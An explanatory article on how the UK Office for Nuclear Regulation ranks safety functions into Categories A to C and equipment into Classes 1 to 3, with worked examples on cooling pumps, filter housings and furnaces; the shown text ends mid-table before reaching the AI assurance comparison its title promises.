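# Safety categories and equipment classes in UK nuclear regulation, and what they offer the assurance of AI systems

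## What do British regulators mean by safety categories and classes?

In British nuclear regulation, a safety category is the rank of a job that someone or something must do to protect people from radiation, and a safety class is the rank of the equipment that does the job. Categories run from A (the most important) to C, and classes from 1 (the most demanding) to 3. The companies that design and operate nuclear plants assign both, and government inspectors judge whether the result is sound. The class determines how strict the company must be when it designs, buys, tests and maintains the equipment.

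A cooling pump shows how categories and classes fit together. A power reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel can overheat and radioactive material can escape. Removing decay heat from the core is therefore a safety function, and a company would normally put it in Category A because failure could do so much harm. The function doesn't specify what equipment removes the heat. If the designers choose an electric pump as the main way to move water through the core, that pump goes into Class 1 because it is the principal means of delivering a Category A function. A backup pump of a different design, on which the company relies less heavily, might go into Class 2, but the function stays in Category A whichever pump is running.

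### Who sets the rules, and how far they bind

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the independent regulator of nuclear safety in Great Britain. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate a nuclear power station, a fuel factory or any other defined nuclear installation without a site licence from ONR, which attaches conditions to each licence. Condition 23 requires the licence holder to produce an adequate safety case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that justifies safety at each stage of a plant's life. The term covers all the documents, from the top-level claims to the calculations and test records. The licence holder owns the case and cannot delegate its responsibility for safety to a designer or contractor.

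The operator applies categories and classes through this safety case. The main text on them is ONR's technical assessment guide *Categorisation of safety functions and classification of structures, systems and components (SSCs)* (NS-TAST-GD-094, issue 2.1, May 2025). The guide links the two rankings to several licence conditions. The operator's arrangements for writing safety cases (condition 14) should set out the method, the safety case itself (condition 23) should apply it, and the programme of examination, maintenance and testing (condition 28) should keep each item as dependable as its class implies.

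A second legal duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators describe this as a duty to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The current edition of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2020) explains that where good practice does not settle the matter, a company must keep adding measures until it can show that the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A company could not justify leaving out the backup pump by showing that it would cost slightly more than it was worth.

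Most ALARP arguments never reach that comparison. ONR expects a safety case to start from relevant good practice, meaning the engineering standards and methods that the industry and its regulators already accept. It reports that companies that follow this practice generally end up with tolerable risks. Numerical thresholds serve as a check. The boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. Below 1 in a million per year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both, though the legal duty to reduce it still applies.

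Law of this kind is goal-setting, meaning that Parliament states the outcome and leaves the company to choose the means. Accordingly, ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and the technical assessment guides beneath them tell inspectors what to look for. They mostly use "should", they are not design standards, and they do not impose a classification scheme on anyone. In the draft edition, ONR states that there is "no prescribed scheme", while noting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends three categories and three classes. Inspectors can use the schemes in the guide as a starting point for judging whatever scheme a company has devised.

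ONR accepts safety cases that depart from the SAPs, but the company must then demonstrate an equivalent outcome, and inspectors may examine that demonstration in greater depth. Inspectors also have a list of features that any scheme should have. A scheme should define its ranks and how they are assigned, keep the ranking of functions distinct from the ranking of equipment, and be specific enough that two people working separately would give the same item the same rank. It should also allow some flexibility for unforeseen circumstances, which makes consistency harder to achieve and leaves some decisions to judgement.

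### Functions, equipment and people

A safety function is a purpose that somebody or something must achieve for the sake of safety. ONR wants companies to describe it with as little reference as possible to the physical means. A reactor has three fundamental safety functions:

- control of reactivity, which means keeping the nuclear chain reaction within bounds and preventing it from restarting after a fault;
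- removal of heat from the core;
- confinement of radioactive material.

Other facilities have close equivalents. A plant that handles fissile material must prevent an accidental chain reaction, a store of heat-generating waste must control temperature, and every facility must confine its radioactive material. Some companies add protection against direct radiation as a fourth.

These purposes are too broad to rank usefully, so analysts break them down. In ONR's example of a spent fuel pond, they divide temperature control into monitoring the temperature and water level, detecting leaks, circulating the coolant and passing the heat to a heat sink such as the sea or the air. They continue at least until it is clear which equipment or people deliver each function. If they stop too early, a single category covers tasks of very different importance.

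The basic unit of equipment is the structure, system or component (SSC), which is any physical item that contributes to a safety function, either directly or by supporting another item that does. ONR divides SSCs into two groups, both of which receive a class. A safety system acts only in response to a fault, like an emergency pump that stands idle until the ordinary flow stops. A safety-related system is used in normal operation and also benefits safety, like the pump that circulates the pond water all year round.

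People can deliver safety functions too. If the safety case relies on an operator to open a valve within thirty minutes, the company should rank that action by a method similar to the one for equipment. The term "safety measure" covers equipment, passive features such as a shielding wall, and human actions. ONR prefers passive features to active equipment, and automatic equipment to measures that need a person to act.

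### Defence in depth and the analysis of faults

British practice follows the international principle of defence in depth, which uses successive independent layers of protection so that when one fails the next can compensate. ONR describes five levels, which the right-hand column below applies to reactor cooling.

| Level | Aim | In the cooling case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Pipes and pumps with generous design margins |
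| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | Temperature alarms and controls that restore the flow |
| 3 | Control faults within the design basis | An emergency pump that starts when the normal flow stops |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit the accident | Extra means of getting water to a damaged core |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering, evacuation, iodine tablets |

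Safety-related systems mostly work at levels 1 and 2, and safety systems at levels 3 to 5. ONR sees less value in detailed classification at level 5, where the measures are mainly emergency services and public protection, often outside the licence holder's control.

The highest classes usually sit at level 3 rather than level 1, even though preventing a fault is better than coping with one. Normal control systems are often too complex, and normal pipework too extensive, to build entirely to the top standard at a reasonable cost, whereas an emergency system can be small and simple. ONR accepts this but asks inspectors to check that the spread of classes across the levels is reasonable and balanced.

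Two kinds of analysis largely determine which faults the layers must withstand. Design basis analysis tests the design, under deliberately harsh assumptions, against the faults that the plant must be able to survive. In its 2026 draft, ONR lets companies leave out internal faults that they expect less often than about once in 100,000 years. They can also leave out faults whose consequences, with no safety measures working, would stay below a dose limit that rises as the fault becomes rarer. For people off the site, the limit is 1 millisievert (a unit of radiation dose) for faults more frequent than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for the rarest faults the analysis covers.

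For each remaining design basis fault, the analysts assume the worst single failure anywhere in the safety measures they rely on, the worst combination of equipment that the rules allow to be out for maintenance, and the least favourable starting condition. For the pumps, this means the remaining equipment must still cool the core when one pump is out for maintenance and another fails to start.

Probabilistic safety analysis uses realistic estimates rather than the pessimistic ones used in design basis analysis. It combines the frequency of each fault with the chance that each safety measure fails, including through human error, software failure and single causes that disable several items at once. The result is an estimate of overall risk and of which weaknesses contribute most to it. Safety categories should link explicitly to the design basis analysis. For classes, the Western European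 Nuclear Regulators Association relies primarily on fixed engineering rules, complemented by probabilities and judgement. ONR treats the association's reference levels as good practice for existing reactors. Facilities with the largest hazards add a third analysis, of severe accidents, which ONR wants partly because the first two may be wrong or incomplete.

### Why the function comes first

ONR expects companies to rank functions separately from equipment, and normally before it, so that "preconceived design solutions" do not influence the outcome. For example, a design team may have already chosen a commercial pump that a Class 1 specification would rule out. If the team ranks the cooling function and the pump together, it has an incentive to understate the importance of cooling so that it can keep the pump. Setting the function's category first, based on the harm that loss of cooling would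 cause, removes that incentive. The pump must then meet the resulting standard or be replaced.

A second error is to give cooling a lower category because a plant has four cooling pumps and hardly depends on any one of them. According to ONR, the number and nature of the cooling systems should not affect the category of decay heat removal, just as the design of a relief valve should not affect the category of relieving excess pressure. If all cooling stops, the fuel overheats to the same degree whether the plant has one pump or four. Spare pumps make total failure less likely, but a company should credit that benefit to the equipment. Using it to lower the category as well would count it twice.

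The order of the two steps helps discipline analysts' judgement, but it cannot make the category wholly independent of the design. ONR itself claims only "some conceptual separation", and two features of the method explain why. First, once analysts have broken heat removal down as far as "circulate the coolant", they have already assumed a plant that cools itself with a moving fluid. Second, the category depends partly on how often the function will be needed, and for an emergency function that depends on how reliable the ordinary equipment is. Design and analysis therefore inform each other, and analysts revise the ranking as the design matures. At an old plant, the equipment is already in place before anyone applies a modern scheme to it, although ONR asks for the same separation when a company modifies such a plant.

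### Where the documents stand

The SAPs go back to 1979. ONR prepared the current edition, published in 2014, after the 2011 Fukushima accident and made minor corrections in January 2020. This edition remains in use until ONR publishes a full revision, which is under way. At the start of the review, ONR (2025) planned to publish in summer 2026. The public consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and ONR (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version.

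Other guidance is also changing. In February 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued nine principles on applying ALARP and its environmental counterpart, which ONR welcomed in *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). New guidance on safety cases followed in June. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), ONR deputy director Colin Tait said it was meant to return the safety case to its original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk.

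The draft SAPs keep the two rankings. The clearest change is that the draft assigns classes to safety measures, whereas the 2014 principle assigns them to structures, systems and components, so a human action is now classed with the equipment it supports. The numbers around the rankings are less settled. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposes to raise the dose below which inspectors stop asking for improvements in the design basis analysis, from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts for people off the site and from 0.1 to 0.5 for people on it. It also intends to update the risk framework again after a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

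The draft also renumbers the principles, and three labels change their meaning.

| Subject | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | EKP.3 | KP.4 |
| Identifying safety functions | EKP.4 | ECS.1 |
| Categorising safety functions | ECS.1 | ECS.2 |
| Identifying safety measures | EKP.5 | ECS.3 |
| Classifying equipment or safety measures | ECS.2 | ECS.4 |
| Codes and standards | ECS.3 | ECS.7 |

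"ECS.2" therefore refers to the classification of equipment when it appears in a safety case from 2020, but to the categorisation of functions when it appears in the draft. The technical assessment guide of May 2025 uses the 2014 numbers and is next due for review in May 2028.

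## How is a safety function put in Category A, B or C?

ONR's Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) put a safety function in Category A if it plays a principal role in ensuring nuclear safety, Category B if it makes a significant contribution, and Category C otherwise. These definitions rank the categories but don't set a boundary between "principal" and "significant". ONR's example scheme therefore starts with two numbers: the radiation dose someone could receive if the function failed, and how often the plant needs the function. The analyst then adjusts the result by judgement.

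One of ONR's examples shows that the same equipment can have functions in different categories. A tank of water shields sealed radioactive sources, and a treatment system takes water out, filters it and pumps it back. If the system leaked badly, the sources could quickly lose their shielding and an operator could receive a fatal dose, so ONR considers that keeping the system watertight is likely to be a Category A function. If the system stopped cleaning the water, the sources might slowly corrode and an operator might swallow or inhale a little contamination, so maintaining the water quality could be a Category C function.

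### The factors in the principles

The current SAPs list three factors that a method should take into account (principle ECS.1):

- the consequence of failing to deliver the function;
- the likelihood that the plant will call on the function;
- the extent to which the plant needs the function, directly or indirectly, to prevent faults, protect against them or limit their consequences.

The last factor is the hardest to measure. It covers functions that don't protect anyone directly. For example, cooling the room that houses an emergency pump's electronics has no direct effect on the reactor core, but the pump may fail without it.

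In the 2026 draft, ONR still says a method "should" consider consequence and likelihood, but makes the other factors optional. A method "may" also consider how much the function matters for ending a fault sequence or reaching a stable, safe state, and its importance relative to functions at other levels of defence in depth. On a plain reading, a company could satisfy the draft principle with a scheme that uses only dose and frequency. Under the current edition, an inspector can still ask how the scheme deals with the third factor.

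### Step 1: dose against frequency

ONR's example scheme has two steps, and the first is mostly arithmetic. The analyst works out the unmitigated dose, which is what an individual could receive if nothing delivered the function and no other measure protected them. The analyst does this once for a person on the licensed site and once for a person outside it. In the draft SAPs, ONR describes the calculation as finding the maximum dose to a worker on the site and to a person outside it, who might be standing directly downwind of a release.

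Analysts rarely need new calculations for this. If the function protects against a design basis fault, they can reuse the pessimistic figure from the company's design basis analysis. For any other function, ONR accepts a best estimate.

The second number is the frequency of demand, and the way to find it depends on the kind of function. Analysts usually treat a function that the plant needs in normal operation, such as keeping radioactive material inside a vessel, as being in continuous demand. If the vessel fails, the material escapes, even if nothing else has gone wrong. The category then depends only on dose, because the frequency of demand can't justify a lower one.

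For a function that responds to faults, the analyst adds up the best-estimate frequencies of all the fault sequences that need it. Suppose an emergency cooling function has to cope with a break in any of twenty sections of pipe, and each section breaks about once in 20,000 years. The analyst should use the total frequency, which is about once in 1,000 years. Without this rule, a company could lower a function's category by describing one fault as many rarer ones. In the draft SAPs, ONR also tells inspectors that companies should not subdivide similar faults to evade the requirements for design basis safety measures.

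Some functions are needed only after another has failed. If a furnace overheats once in ten years, and the system that cuts its power fails once in 1,000 attempts, a separate function that relieves the pressure is needed only once in 10,000 years. ONR accepts this reasoning, so a later line of protection can fall in a lower frequency band than an earlier one.

The analyst then plots dose and frequency on two charts, one for people off the site and one for people on it. Each chart has three regions, from Category C for small doses and rare demands to Category A for large doses and frequent demands. The charts use the same frequency scale but different dose scales, because ONR tolerates higher accident doses for people on the site than for the public.

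| | Off-site chart | On-site chart |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies marked (per year) | 1 in 1,000; 1 in 10,000; 1 in 100,000 | The same |
| Doses marked (millisieverts, mSv) | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0.1, 2, 20, 200, 500 |

If the charts put a function in different categories, it takes the higher one. A function whose failure could kill a worker but would barely affect the public therefore gets its category from the on-site chart. If a function falls close to a boundary and the numbers are uncertain, the analyst should assume the higher category.

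ONR's written guidance gives a few points on these charts. In its example of a filter housing, which must always contain radioactive dust, ONR refers to a boundary at 2 mSv on the on-site chart. A worker dose of either 3 mSv or 100 mSv puts the function in Category B. ONR also expects functions that protect against design basis faults to be in Category A or B, so Category C should mostly contain functions whose failure would cause doses too low to require design basis analysis.

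The regions are an average of those that many companies were already using, and ONR settled on them after long discussion inside and outside the organisation. They don't come from a calculation of acceptable risk. The charts in ONR's 2019 revision of the guide have the same dose and frequency marks as those in the current issue. An average of existing practice is a sensible starting point for an inspector because it shows what experienced operators have found workable. It is weaker evidence that the boundaries are in the right place, since companies with similar habits could all have set them too high or too low.

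Partly for that reason, ONR doesn't ask companies to copy the charts. A company that uses this approach should choose regions that suit its own operations, the structure of its safety case and any arrangements it shares with neighbouring sites. The boundaries may reasonably differ between a reprocessing plant and a power station. Inspectors judge whether the scheme leads to equipment that matches good practice, and whether doing more in each case would be grossly disproportionate.

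### The Target 4 lines

Both charts also show two reference lines from Target 4, a part of the SAPs that inspectors use to judge design basis analysis. The upper line, the basic safety level, separates tolerable results from unacceptable ones and rises in steps as faults become rarer. The lower line, the basic safety objective, is a much smaller dose that is the same at every frequency.

The 2026 draft renames Target 4 "Risk Indicator 4" and replaces the basic safety objective with a "regulatory focus level". The values are as follows.

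| | On site (mSv) | Off site (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety level, faults more frequent than 1 in 1,000 per year | 20 | 1 |
| Basic safety level, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year | 200 | 10 |
| Basic safety level, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year | 500 | 100 |
| Basic safety objective (2014 edition) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Regulatory focus level (2026 draft) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The lower line therefore rises fivefold on site and tenfold off site. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) explains that the new name should make clear that the number guides inspectors' attention and is not a target for companies. ONR supports the new figures mainly with arguments about routine exposure over a year. Under official guidance on the radiation regulations, for instance, employers are already expected to make doses above 1 mSv a year unlikely for staff who don't work directly with radiation, so ONR considers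 0.5 mSv a proportionate benchmark. ONR applies the same two figures to accidents without giving a separate reason, although limiting the dose from a single accident is different from limiting a dose that recurs every year.

Neither the consultation document nor the draft principle on categorisation indicates that the change moves any category boundary. The consultation document lists the raised values but doesn't mention categories, and the draft principle contains no dose figures. The charts are in the separate technical assessment guide, which ONR last issued in May 2025, and they still show the old objective.

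The boundaries also shouldn't move automatically, because categories depend on the dose people would receive with no protection, while inspectors compare the regulatory focus level with the dose that remains when the safety measures work. If an emergency system cuts a potential dose of 50 mSv to 0.3 mSv, the new on-site level means that inspectors would no longer press for a further reduction. The function is still just as important, because the potential dose is still 50 mSv. Even if ONR redrew the on-site chart with the new line at 0.5 mSv, that line would be well below the 2 mSv boundary in the filter example.

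The basic safety level is more closely connected to the categories, because ONR also compares it with unmitigated doses to decide which faults need design basis analysis. But it can't determine a function's category by itself, because Target 4 is based on the frequency of each initiating fault, while the charts use the total frequency of demands on a function from every fault that needs it. A function can therefore sit higher on the chart than any of the faults it protects against.

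### Step 2: what the numbers leave out

After using the charts to find an initial category, the analyst considers factors that are harder to quantify. ONR offers no detailed rules for this step. It treats the factors as prompts for inspectors to find out how a company's own scheme deals with them.

| Factor | What the analyst considers | Likely effect on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic and severe accident analysis | Whether the wider analysis gives the function more importance than step 1 did | Up |
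| Longer-term risk | Dangers during recovery and clean-up after an accident | Up |
| Nature of on-site doses | How many people, what training they have, how fast the harm occurs | Up or down |
| Place in defence in depth | Which levels the function serves, and what other functions stand behind it | Up or down |
| Partial delivery | Whether a half-working function would reduce the harm or make it worse | Depends on the case |
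| Role in reaching a stable, safe state | Whether the function brings the plant under control or keeps it safe afterwards | Often down for the later task |

Severe accident analysis belongs on this list partly because the lowest frequency marked on the charts is 1 in 100,000 per year, and some functions matter only in accidents rarer than that. An analyst using frequency alone might rank these functions very low, even though they could be the last protection against a large release.

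The last row reflects a distinction that some companies already make between two tasks after a reactor fault. The first is to get the plant into a controlled state. The second is to bring it to a stable, safe state, in which the chain reaction has stopped, heat removal is adequate and any continuing release is limited. These companies give the functions needed for the second task a lower category. A function's place in defence in depth can also raise or lower its category. A function that serves several levels may deserve a higher category, while a company may lower the category of a preventive function if it raises that of a protective one to compensate.

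ONR's list includes the number of people exposed only for doses on the site, although an off-site release could reach far more people. Probabilistic analysis can address some of this concern, since ONR has a separate indicator for accidents that could cause 100 or more deaths. Below that threshold, a company that copied ONR's list word for word would have no explicit reason to distinguish a release that reached one farmhouse from one that reached a town. Such a company would do well to add a question about how many members of the public could be exposed.

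### Why spare equipment cannot lower a category

ONR rules out refining a category on the grounds that the plant has several machines that can do the job, as the example of the four cooling pumps showed. The 2014 SAPs state that categorisation should take "no account" of redundancy (several similar items), diversity (items that work in different ways) or independence. The wording is slightly softer in the 2025 guide ("should not usually") and the 2026 draft ("should generally take no account"), which leaves room for an unusual case without changing the rule.

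Crediting spare equipment would make the argument circular, as well as counting the same benefit twice. Suppose a plant needs emergency cooling once in ten years and has four pumps, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four fail together. The company might argue that the plant will lose cooling only once in 100,000 years, so the function belongs in a low category. The low category would permit a low class, so the company could buy cheaper pumps and test them less often. But the 1 in 10,000 figure depends on good pumps and frequent tests, so the company would no longer have reason to believe it.

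The furnace example avoids this problem because it describes two functions separately. The system that cuts the power has its own category, assigned without credit for the pressure relief behind it, so the company must still build it to a standard that supports the claimed failure rate of once in 1,000 attempts. Only the later function benefits from that figure. The distinction can be slight in practice, because an analyst can redescribe one function with two pieces of equipment as two functions with one piece each. An inspector therefore has to check how the company divided the functions as well as which category it gave each one.

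### The filter housing in three versions

ONR tests the whole method on one example. An air filter in an airtight housing is connected to the ventilation of a laboratory that handles radioactive material. The air in the laboratory stays well within its contamination limits, but radioactive dust builds up in the filter over time. The safety function is to contain that dust, and ONR asks which category this function should have if the housing could suddenly fail.

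In the first version the housing hangs inside the laboratory. When it fails, the dust falls on a worker standing below, who inhales enough to receive a dose of 3 mSv. Nobody outside the laboratory is affected, because the room acts as a second barrier. The on-site chart puts the function in Category B, which would normally lead to a Class 2 housing.

ONR then notes that the laboratory monitors its air for radioactivity and has arrangements for evacuation. The worker is highly trained, wears a dust mask because of other hazards, and is one of the staff whose doses the employer formally monitors. The calculated dose is only just above 2 mSv, even with many pessimistic assumptions. ONR concludes that Category B may be grossly disproportionate here, and that the company might be able to justify Category C and a Class 3 housing.

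In the second version the filter is on the outside of the building, near the site canteen. The dust disperses a little before anyone inhales it, so each person receives only 2 mSv, but 100 people are exposed. Many are catering and office staff who don't work with radiation, and no significant measures exist to reduce their dose. The initial result is again Category B. This time ONR sees a good argument for keeping Category B and the more reliable Class 2 housing.

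The third version raises the dose to 100 mSv and the number of people to 1,000, all still on the site. The chart still gives Category B, but ONR considers it reasonable to raise the function to Category A and ask for a Class 1 housing.

| Version | Dose to each person | People exposed | Dose × people (person-mSv) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the laboratory | 3 mSv | 1 | 3 | B | Possibly C |
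| Filter near the canteen | 2 mSv | 100 | 200 | B | B |
| Large release on the site | 100 mSv | 1,000 | 100,000 | B | A |

All three cases start in Category B because the chart has an axis for the dose to one person but none for the number of people exposed. The total dose in the last case is more than 30,000 times the total in the first, yet both fall in the same region of the chart. After refinement, the canteen case ends in a higher category than the laboratory case, although its individual dose is lower.

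### How far to trust the chart

The example suggests that the chart should start the discussion but not decide the outcome. Two analysts who start from the chart with the same dose and frequency will get the same initial category, and most of the numbers they need are already in the fault analysis. A company that wants to depart from the result also has a definite category to argue against. In the laboratory case, it would need to show that Category B was grossly disproportionate, which is harder than asserting that the worker was well protected.

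The refinement step loses some of that consistency because ONR doesn't say how many people must be exposed before a category should rise. In its examples, 2 mSv to 100 people can stay in Category B, and 100 mSv to 1,000 people should probably move to Category A. Two competent analysts could still disagree about 100 mSv to ten people or 20 mSv to 200. A company could reduce the disagreement by adding its own thresholds for group size to its scheme, which would help meet ONR's general expectation that different users should reach the same category.

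The laboratory case also fits poorly with the rest of the method. Step 1 excludes protective measures so that they can't make a function look less important, but in step 2, air monitoring, evacuation and dust masks all help to lower the category. ONR says that these measures do not detract from the significance of the housing's function, and relies on the argument that a Class 2 housing would be disproportionate for such a small risk. That argument is mainly about equipment, so a company could keep the two rankings more separate by leaving the function in Category B and arguing for a cheaper housing when it assigns the class.

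Using a best-estimate dose may be a simpler way to the same result. ONR accepts best-estimate doses for functions outside design basis analysis, and a fault with a dose of 3 mSv wouldn't normally need that analysis because the dose is below the lowest on-site basic safety level of 20 mSv. If the pessimistic assumptions add more than 1 mSv to the estimate, a realistic calculation would put the function below the 2 mSv boundary without relying on masks or training. The category would then depend on the quality of the dose estimate, which an inspector can check.

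Even the corrected category is not enough for the 1,000 exposed people. ONR warns that its other principles would weigh strongly against a design in which a single failure of a single barrier could harm so many people. Category A would require the company to build an excellent filter housing, but not to add a second barrier or put the filter somewhere else, either of which might protect people better.

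## How is equipment put in Class 1, 2 or 3?

Equipment gets its class from the category of the function it serves and from how heavily the safety case relies on it. A third way of cooling a reactor, behind the Class 1 pump and its Class 2 backup, would go into Class 3. The class indicates how confident the company needs to be that the item will do its job.

ONR defines the classes in its current principles as follows:

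- Class 1 is any structure, system or component (SSC) that forms a principal means of fulfilling a Category A function.
- Class 2 is any SSC that makes a significant contribution to fulfilling a Category A function, or forms a principal means of ensuring a Category B function.
- Class 3 is any other SSC that contributes to a categorised function.

The example scheme in the technical assessment guide turns these definitions into a table.

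| How the item serves the function | If the function is in Category A | If it is in Category B | If it is in Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the principal means | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| As a significant means | Class 2 | Class 3 | No class given |
| In some other way | Class 3 | No class given | No class given |

A backup for a Category C function has no class in the table, but the wording of the definition would put it in Class 3. A company that writes its own scheme should decide how to classify these backups, or two engineers could treat the same one differently.

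ONR expects new plants to achieve the combinations in the table. When a company reviews the safety case for an existing plant or modifies the plant, it uses the table as the modern standard for comparison, and it needs a robust argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) to justify any departure. Classes reflect only nuclear safety, so a turbine isn't put in a high class just because a breakdown would cost the company a lot of electricity sales.

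### Principal, significant and other means

The current principles list "the probability that the item will be called upon" as a factor in the class. The frequency of demand has already helped to set the function's category. ONR avoids counting it twice by considering only the share of the demand that falls on the particular item, which it calls the item's prominence. ONR's 2026 draft uses the word "prominence" in the principle itself.

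Equipment that prevents faults during normal operation is usually in continuous or frequent use, so the analyst starts by treating it as the principal means. The prominence of equipment that responds to a fault usually depends on its place in defence in depth. Prominence often matches the order in which systems act, but ONR says this is "by no means always" so.

The electric furnace from the previous section has equipment in all three classes. If the furnace overheats, it could rupture and fatally contaminate the operator, so stopping the fault is a Category A function. The system that detects the high temperature and cuts the power is in Class 1, including its sensors, signal processing, trip logic and power contactors. Bursting discs, which relieve the pressure if the power stays on, might be in Class 2. A fire alarm that warns the operator to leave and a filtered cell around the furnace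 may both be in Class 3.

An analyst could also treat pressure relief as a separate function, with the discs as its principal means. ONR expects this to put the discs in Class 2 as well, because the function is needed less often, which lowers its category. This is reassuring because a company then can't gain much by choosing one description over the other.

### Why one system must be the principal means

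Suppose a reactor has two cooling systems, each able to do the whole job. The designers might argue that neither is more important than the other and call both "significant". Both would then go into Class 2, leaving cooling, a Category A function, with no Class 1 equipment. ONR therefore expects the company to name one system as the principal means. That system goes into the class that matches the function's category, and only the backup may go into a lower one.

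Labelling a system the principal means of a function affects more than its class. In its draft, ONR asks that the principal means of a high-category function keep working after any single random failure, including a failure in its support services. If it is a safety system, it should also detect faults in more than one way, preferably by measuring different variables. A company that named no principal means could try to avoid these expectations too.

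The rule doesn't set how many systems a plant needs. A single Class 1 system may be enough for some Category A functions, while a frequent fault may also require a Class 2 system as a backup. ONR typically expects protection against design basis faults to include Class 1 and Class 2 equipment, possibly with Class 3 equipment as a further layer. It doesn't normally accept two Class 2 systems in place of one Class 1 system.

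### Items with several functions, and their parts

Many items serve more than one function. Each takes the class required by its highest-category function, and its parts normally inherit that class. The treatment system for the water tank that shields radioactive sources has a Category A function (keeping the water in) and a Category C function (keeping the water clean). Applying the rule to the whole system would put every part in Class 1, including the filter element.

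ONR regards that as needless, and separates the parts according to the function they serve.

| Parts of the water treatment system | Function | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Flanges, pipework, seals around the sensors, pump body | Keep the water in (Category A) | 1 |
| Pump impeller, filter element, sensors, control system | Keep the water clean (Category C) | 3 |

One pump therefore contains parts in two classes. The company can justify the split by breaking the functions down further, as here, or in simple cases by explaining what the part does or doesn't contribute. The explanation may take account of spare or independent parts within the system. Spare equipment can't lower a function's category, but it can help show that the function depends less on a particular part.

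Under the current principles, ONR lets a company apply different standards to different parts of an item only if the company can show that the item delivers its functions independently of one another. For example, if a broken impeller could crack the pump body, it could also make the tank lose its water, so the argument for Class 3 would fail.

Analysts can also classify a group of items together. The group should generally include everything needed to deliver a function in a particular way, which usually means physically connected items such as sensors, control equipment, pumps, power supplies and any duplicate channels. Analysts usually classify unconnected systems separately.

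### Support services and the boundaries between classes

An emergency pump needs electricity for its motor, oil for its bearings and perhaps cooling water. ONR treats services like these as part of the system they support, so they take the system's class unless it could still perform its function without them. Without this rule, a company could connect a Class 1 pump to an ordinary power supply that fails in the same storm that disables the normal cooling.

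Whether the exception applies depends on what would happen if the equipment stopped working. Suppose a ventilation unit cools the room that houses the pump's electronics. If the electronics would overheat within an hour without cooling and the pump has to run for a day, the unit belongs in Class 1 with the pump. If tests show that the electronics work for a week in a hot room, the company can argue for a lower class.

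The 2026 draft adds some detail on essential services, which include electricity, gas, water, compressed air, fuel and lubricants. These services should last long enough to bring the plant to a stable, safe state and keep it there until the plant no longer needs them or staff can connect other supplies. Different systems may together provide a service, such as an uninterruptible supply for the first minutes and a longer-term source after that. ONR also warns that cross-connections to services for lower-category functions should not weaken the supply.

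Failures can also spread through other kinds of connection. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association requires that the failure of an item not cause the failure of another item in a higher class. For the same reason, ONR asks for suitably designed interfaces between classes, and puts any equipment that stops a failure from spreading into the higher class.

For example, a Class 1 protection system might send its temperature readings to a Class 3 display. An electrical fault in the display could travel back along the cable, so the designers fit an isolating device between the two. They put that device in Class 1, because otherwise the protection system would depend on a lower-class component to block the display's faults.

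Together, these rules can extend a high class well beyond the item first assigned to it. Naming a motor-driven pump as the principal means may also put its generator, the generator's fuel supply and several isolating devices into Class 1. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer a principal means that needs little support.

### Refining the class

The table gives only an initial class. ONR suggests three further factors to consider, again as prompts for inspectors rather than detailed rules.

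One factor is whether the item's own failure could start a fault or make an existing one worse. A crane above a cooling pipe may have no important safety function, but it could break the pipe if it fell during an earthquake. The table can leave out this danger because it is based on what an item does when it works. ONR usually deals with the danger when assigning the class, not the category, because it depends on how the item is built and how it might fail.

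Another factor is whether the plant needs more reliability to meet its overall risk targets. The table might put a system in Class 2, while the probabilistic safety analysis shows that the risk is too high unless the system fails less often. The company may then have to move it to Class 1 or add another system. The same kind of analysis can sometimes support a lower class. Each class has an expected range of reliability, so a system's class should be reconsidered if the reliability it needs is outside that range.

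This check matters because the table does not cover the total risk from a plant. A designer could classify every item correctly and still have too few systems, or systems that a single fire could destroy. ONR says that following a classification process does not by itself show that the safety measures are sufficient or that the remaining risk is ALARP.

The last factor is when the plant needs the item after a fault, and for how long. It is the easiest of the three to misuse, and ONR clarified what it expects here in the May 2025 issue of the guide.

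### Why there is no fixed cut-off time

Equipment that the plant needs only late in an accident can sometimes have a lower class, because the fuel produces less heat as time passes and staff have longer to repair a failure or bring in a replacement. A company might want a simple rule for this, such as lowering the class by one for anything needed only after 24 hours.

ONR doesn't normally accept such a rule without further justification, because the passing of time doesn't in itself make an item less important. The deciding factor is whether people could restore the function before the consequences grew worse, which varies between plants and faults. ONR expects companies to show case by case that people could do this.

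Suppose a pump has to circulate water through a fuel pond for several weeks after a fault. If it stops on the tenth day, the pond takes 40 hours to reach its temperature limit, and staff can fit a spare pump in eight. That 32-hour margin is a good reason to put the pump in a lower class. But if radiation keeps everyone out of the pump room for 60 hours, the pond will pass its limit before anyone can start the repair. A 24-hour rule would wrongly give the pump the same class in both cases, because it is needed equally late in each.

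If the company's scheme already puts a function in a lower category because the plant needs it later, the company can't also use that delay to lower the class of the equipment.

### Two ways to remove decay heat

One of ONR's examples shows why the first system to act need not be the principal means. It concerns a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, that is still being designed. Removing decay heat after a fault is again a Category A function. The fault analysis shows that the plant needs two independent systems, and each can remove all the heat alone.

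| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
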